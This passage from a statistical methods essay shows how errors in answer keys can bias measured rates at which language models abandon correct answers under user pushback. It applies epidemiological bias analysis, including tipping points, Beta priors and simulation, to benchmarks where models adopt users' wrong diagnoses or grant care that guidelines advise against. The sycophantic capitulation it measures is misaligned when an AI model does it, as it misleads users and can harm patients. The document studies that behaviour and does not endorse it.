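The careful model's measured rate is 3.70 percent and the obstinate model's is 3.04 percent. This gap of about 0.7 points is smaller than π, which is 2.2 percent for both models, so the rule does not guarantee that the order is correct, and wrong keys did in fact reverse it. The careful model would have needed at least 49 changes, instead of 34, for a tester to be sure that it gave up right answers more often than the obstinate model.

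Larger gaps between models easily exceed ε/p. In the test by Manczak and colleagues, wrong suggestions lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on MedQA by 42.6 points and GPT-4.1's by 3.0. Claude must have changed at least 47 percent of its marked-right answers. GPT-4.1 could have changed at most about 11 percent, even if it corrected every answer marked wrong. The gap between the two models is therefore at least 35 points, while ε/p is 3.2 percent with 2.9 percent of keys wrong.

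The rule also works for rates that don't depend on the first answer, with ε in place of π. *EchoBench* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) showed 24 models 2,122 medical images, along with a user's incorrect diagnosis, and counted how often each model gave that diagnosis. The rate, as a share of all the questions, was 45.98 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 59.15 percent for GPT-4.1, so errors in the key could have reversed their order only if more than 13 percent of the keys were wrong. But Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 58.42 percent, and a 1 percent error rate in the key would be enough to put its order relative to GPT-4.1 in doubt.

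Even a gap that passes the rule could be due to chance in a test of 50 questions. To guard against both key errors and sampling error, a tester can calculate a confidence interval for the gap between the measured rates and check that the whole interval lies above *m*.

### Tipping points

When the ranking rule fails, the tester can ask how many wrong keys it would take to change the conclusion. If two models have the same π, their corrected rates are equal when

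π = (C\*(A) − C\*(B)) / (D(A) − D(B))

The careful model made six more changes than the obstinate one. If the careful model changed every wrong answer and the obstinate model changed none, six wrong answers among the 920 would make them equal, and a seventh would reverse their order. If their D values differ by less, a tie or reversal takes more wrong answers. The table converts these numbers into key error rates.

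| Careful model's D minus obstinate model's D | Wrong answers among the 920 | ε if r is 30% | ε if r is 50% | ε if r is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 6 | 2.0% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 75 points (the actual value) | 8 | 2.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 50 points | 12 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 25 points | 24 | 8.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |

(An earlier calculation put the turning point at about 12 wrong answers for the actual D values. It kept the true rates fixed and asked when the measured ranking would go wrong. Here the measured rates are fixed, because they are what the tester has.)

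The tester can't see D, but the measured correction rates are 60.5 and 4.5 percent, so a difference of around 50 points is plausible. With that difference and an r of 50 percent, the ranking fails at an ε of 2.4 percent, which is below the estimate for MedQA, so the tester should not claim that the obstinate model is firmer. By contrast, the gap between the highest and lowest rates in the test by Ping and colleagues is 13.7 points. Errors in the key could close that gap only if at least 13.7 percent of one of the two models' marked-right answers were wrong.

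*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* calculates how much undocumented stress the comparison group would need to have for the results to fit a true hazard ratio of 1.2, 1.3 or 1.5. Giving several targets is useful because readers may disagree about how large an effect matters. A pushback study could likewise report the ε at which a model's true rate would fall below 3, 2 and 1 percent.

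Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014) call this kind of calculation target adjustment and raise several objections to it in *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*. It shows whether errors could account for a result but gives no plausible range for the true value, and it is hard to interpret when several biases operate at once. It can also influence the analyst, who may start to find 2 percent more believable than 3 after learning that the ranking fails at 2.4 percent. So the tester should write down a plausible range for ε before calculating the tipping point.

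### A grid over r and D

The grid below shows the results between the extremes, assuming ε is 4 percent and applying the one-equation correction to the careful model's measured rate of 3.7 percent.

| | D = 20% | D = 50% | D = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **r = 30%** (12 wrong answers) | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| **r = 50%** (20 wrong answers) | 3.3% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| **r = 70%** (28 wrong answers) | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.3% |

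The cell for an r of 70 percent and a D of 80 percent can be checked by hand. At those values, the model matched 28 wrong keys and abandoned 22.4 of those answers, so it abandoned 11.6 of its 892 correct answers, or 1.3 percent.

Each parameter has a larger effect when the other is high. Raising D from 20 to 80 percent lowers the estimate by 0.8 points when r is 30 percent, and by 1.9 points when r is 70 percent. A tester who can find out only one more thing should probably find out whether the script tends to suggest the true answer when the key is wrong, since that can move D across the full range in the table.

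The grid does not show how likely each cell is, so it gives no basis for treating the middle cell as the best estimate or the corners as a kind of confidence interval.

### Probabilistic bias analysis

Epidemiologists deal with this by giving each unknown a probability distribution, or *prior*, and repeating the correction thousands of times, each time with new values drawn from the priors. Lash and colleagues describe a case where this affected a costly decision. More than a dozen studies had linked magnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia, and pooled analyses put the relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3. Some groups called for measures such as moving power lines. When researchers allowed for plausible biases, the range widened to include both no effect and effects too large to fit the surveillance data.

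For a pushback test, the procedure is:

1. Choose distributions for ε, r and D, and record the reasons.
2. Draw one value of each and calculate π = εr/p.
3. Draw a value of C\* from a distribution that reflects sampling error. For 34 changes and 886 kept answers, this can be a Beta distribution with parameters 35 and 887.
4. Calculate C = (C\* − πD) / (1 − π).
5. If the result is negative, set it aside and count it.
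6. Repeat many thousands of times, then report the median, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, and the share of draws set aside.

Suppose the first draw gives an ε of 3 percent, an r of 60 percent and a D of 70 percent. Then π is 0.03 × 0.6 / 0.92, or 1.96 percent. With the measured C\* of 3.7 percent, C is 2.4 percent. If the draw for sampling error gives a C\* of 4.2 percent instead, C is 2.9 percent.

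*Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications* works with counts of people instead of rates, which makes sense for small numbers. For each draw, it calculates the probability that a person recorded as exposed to a weedkiller really was exposed. It then uses a binomial distribution, which works like a series of weighted coin tosses, to draw how many of the 24 exposed cases stay in that group. A pushback tester could draw the number of wrong answers among the 920 in the same way, and then how many of those the model abandoned.

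The audits support fairly wide ranges. For an exam like MedQA, 1 to 5 percent is reasonable for ε, since the estimate of 2.9 percent could be off in either direction. For r, 20 to 80 percent covers the MedQA estimate of about two thirds and most of the virology estimates. For D, the tester can start from each model's measured correction rate. A range of 30 to 90 percent would suit the careful model, and 0 to 10 percent would suit the obstinate one. The careful model's range should be wide because its D also depends on how often the user names the true answer.

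*Probabilistic bias analysis for exposure misclassification of household income by neighbourhood* gives formulas for turning such a range into a Beta distribution. With *x* as the central value and *s* as the width of the range divided by 3.92,

α = *x* [*x*(1 − *x*)/*s*² − 1]

β = (1 − *x*) [*x*(1 − *x*)/*s*² − 1]

For ε, with *x* = 0.03 and a range from 0.01 to 0.05, α is about 8.4 and β about 270. The distribution is skewed, so its middle 95 percent runs from about 0.013 to 0.053. Lash and colleagues advise analysts to plot each distribution before using it, partly to catch differences like this from the intended range.

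We can estimate the careful model's result by hand by adding variances. πD averages about 1.0 point with a standard deviation of 0.5, and sampling error has a standard deviation of 0.6. This gives a corrected rate of about 2.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 1.1 to 4.4. The obstinate model's corrected rate is about 3.0 percent, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.1. The estimates are now in the right order, but the intervals overlap almost completely. The careful model would have the lower rate in only about 60 percent of draws, so the test can't separate the two models.

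Assigning probabilities to the unknowns gives a narrower interval than combining their worst cases. Greenland (2014), in *Sensitivity Analysis and Bias Analysis*, shows this with a study of antibiotics in pregnancy and sudden infant death. The odds ratio was 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 1.11 to 1.83, and Greenland supposed that an unmeasured factor might have multiplied it by between 0.80 and 1.33. Combining the extremes gives 0.83 to 2.29, but treating the factor's range as a distribution gives 0.96 to 1.97, because sampling error and confounding are unlikely to both be large in the same direction, and half the time they partly cancel. For the careful model, applying the worst-case bounds with a λ of 3 percent to the ends of the sampling interval would give 0 to 5.1 percent.

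The narrower interval depends on the priors, though. Horowitz and Manski prefer to report bounds because the data support nothing more precise, while Greenland argues in a 2004 commentary that a sound bounding analysis takes so much work that one may as well do a probabilistic analysis. For a pushback test, the bounds are so easy to calculate that there is little reason not to do both. The priors add nothing to the ranking if the ranking rule already settles it, but otherwise the probabilistic analysis shows which assumptions the ranking depends on.

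### Priors that mislead

A very wide prior isn't neutral, even when it's meant to express ignorance. Since ε can't go below zero, widening its range raises its average. If a tester lets ε take any value from 0 to 20 percent with equal probability, and r and D any value from 0 to 100 percent, ε averages 10 percent and the average correction is 2.7 points. That would bring the careful model's rate down to about 1 percent, even though the tester has learned nothing new about the key.

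About a quarter of those draws are also impossible, because in them the model abandons more wrong answers than the total number of answers it changed. If the tester discards these draws, the average correction drops to about 1.2 points. The result therefore depends heavily on whether they are discarded, which a study might mention only in a footnote.

Lash and colleagues call the uniform distribution "exceptionally unrealistic" because it treats all values inside the range as equally likely and rules out those just beyond it. The exact shape of a smoother curve seems to matter less. In the only published comparison they knew of, results differed little between distributions with the same centre and spread.

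Badly centred priors cause larger errors. Giving both models the same prior for D leaves the ranking wrong, just as assuming a single value of D did. With a prior from 20 to 90 percent for both, the careful model has the lower rate in only about a quarter of draws, because these priors almost rule out the true 75-point difference in D between the models.

Some draws need to be linked. Each repetition should use the same value of ε for both models, because both are scored against the same key. Lash and colleagues make a similar point about studies that give sick and healthy people the same questionnaire, where drawing the two error rates independently will generate many unlikely combinations.

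A large share of impossible draws suggests that the priors are inconsistent with the data. The guide *Probabilistic Sensitivity Analysis* recommends changing the distributions if more than 10 percent of draws fail. If a tester applied the careful model's priors to GPT-OSS-120B's measured rate of 0.41 percent, most draws would fail, since the average correction is about 1 percentage point. In that test a physician had confirmed that the user's claims were false, so D was probably much lower than the prior allowed. Discarding the failed draws would produce a plausible-looking interval and hide the mistake. The tester should instead lower the prior for D and cite the physician's check as the reason.

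Asking clinicians to guess ε may not help much. Lash and colleagues warn that experts tend to be overconfident and to favour evidence that agrees with their own views, and they advise analysts to read the validation studies themselves.

### When wrong keys cluster

So far the calculations have used a single ε for the whole test, but audits find more disputed keys among hard questions. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 invented questions are hard, and 30 of the 40 wrong keys are among them. The careful model's results might then divide like this:

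| | Hard questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Marked-right answers | 140 | 780 |
| Of these, wrong | 15 | 5 |
| Right answers abandoned | 8 of 125 | 10 of 775 |
| Wrong answers left | 12 | 4 |
| **Measured rate C\*** | **14.3%** | **1.8%** |
| **True rate C** | **6.4%** | **1.3%** |

Clustering doesn't affect the overall correction if the overall π and D are right, because the total is still 34 changes out of 920. But it does affect comparisons within the test, where the model appears to give in eight times as often on hard questions in the measured rates, when the true ratio is about five. Applying the overall π of 2.2 percent to the hard questions only reduces their rate from 14.3 percent to 12.8, so the tester needs a separate ε for them.

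Clustering can also link the parameters in a probabilistic analysis. On a hard question a model is more likely to be unsure, which tends to raise both C and D. The model may also be more likely to match a wrong key if the examiner fell for a common misconception. A tester can allow for this by drawing parameters separately for hard and easy questions. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels posts and may make more mistakes on the riskiest ones. The team estimates the model's error rates from posts sampled in the same way as those in the main measurement, because test cases chosen for convenience would give the wrong average error rate.

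Wrong keys can also share a cause. If the answers to 15 questions came from one guideline that is now outdated, they all became wrong together. The average ε may be the same as it would be with independent mistakes, but the number of wrong keys is much less predictable, so a prior that assumes independence will be too narrow.

An error in the key matters most when a test has few scenarios. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor while a simulated patient pressed for care that guidelines advise against. The three scenarios were a CT scan for a headache, antibiotics for sinusitis and opioids for back pain. The key therefore consists of three recommendations, each covering 475 conversations. The sinusitis patient has been ill for eight days, and the guideline reserves antibiotics for symptoms that last ten days or more, get worse after improving,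 or are severe. If a revision lowered the threshold to seven days, the key would be wrong for a third of the conversations.

Models agreed to the request in about 36 percent of all conversations. Setting λ to a third would give bounds of about 5 and 55 percent, which are too wide to be useful. Leaving out each scenario in turn is more informative. The rate is 33 percent without the CT scan, 36 percent without the antibiotics and 41 percent without the opioids, so the general finding doesn't depend on any one recommendation. *MedPRESS* (2026) spreads the risk of errors in the key more widely, over 600 dialogues in three families of scenarios, but a tester would still need to know how many dialogues rest on the same guideline.

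### What a pushback study should report

Peng and colleagues carefully checked how much their results depend on the graders, three language models that judged each conversation. Removing the grader that had also played the patient changed no tested model's capitulation rate by more than 2.7 points. Requiring a unanimous verdict left the tested models in nearly the same order, and two physicians who reviewed 95 conversations almost always agreed with the graders about whether the model had given in. These analyses hold the answer key fixed, so they don't test whether the guidelines are right.

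*The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, a study of software that looks for strokes in head scans, applies the missing kind of analysis to its own reference standard, a consensus of radiologists. It recalculates the software's accuracy for nine combinations of the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity. It then repeats the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from Beta distributions, discards the impossible results and reports the share kept. The two analyses make different assumptions about the radiologists' sensitivity, which needs explaining. The nine combinations use 95, 97 and 99 percent, while the Beta distribution has a mean of 92 percent.

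Such analyses are rare even in epidemiology, though they have become more common, according to *A systematic review of quantitative bias analysis* (2021). *Bias Analysis Gone Bad* (Lash, Ahern and colleagues, 2021) examined three flawed examples, which often lacked a clear model of the errors, a worked calculation and published code, and often used poorly chosen values for the error rates. In a reply, *Dealing With the Inevitable Deficiencies of Bias Analysis—and All Analyses*, Greenland (2021) adds that even a careful interval is only an example of what follows from a set of questionable assumptions. A pushback study should therefore present its corrected interval as conditional on the stated ranges, and report it alongside the measured rate.

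Not every study needs the full procedure. Lash and colleagues consider bias analysis essential when a report recommends a decision that plausible biases could change, such as which model a hospital should use. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues correct their own measurements for false positives once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. If we treat π as equivalent to the false positive rate, a MedQA test with a π of about 2 percent would need a correction whenever C\* is below roughly 20 percent.

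*SAS and R code for probabilistic quantitative bias analysis*, by Fox, Maclehose and Lash, provides programs that researchers can adapt. A study that compares models should also state the measured gap, whether it passes the ranking rule, and the tipping point. For the two invented models, the gap is 0.7 points, it fails the rule, and seven wrong answers among the 920 could be enough to reverse the order. The specimen below gives the remaining details.

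| | Careful model | Obstinate model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First answers marked right | 920 | 920 |
| Marked-right answers changed | 34 | 28 |
| Measured capitulation rate C\* (95% sampling interval) | 3.7% (2.5 to 4.9) | 3.0% (1.9 to 4.2) |
| Measured correction rate G\* | 60.5% | 4.5% |
| How the script chooses the user's answer | Most plausible alternative to the key | Most plausible alternative to the key |
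| Assumed key error rate ε, from audits of similar exams | 1 to 5% | 1 to 5% |
| Worst-case bounds on C, with ε at 5% and r at 100% | 0 to 3.9% | 0 to 3.2% |
| Assumed agreement with wrong keys r, from published scores | 20 to 80% | 20 to 80% |
| Assumed warranted change rate D, from G\* | 30 to 90% | 0 to 10% |
| Corrected rate C (95% interval, including sampling error) | 2.8% (1.1 to 4.4) | 3.0% (1.9 to 4.1) |
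| Impossible draws discarded | Under 1% | Under 1% |
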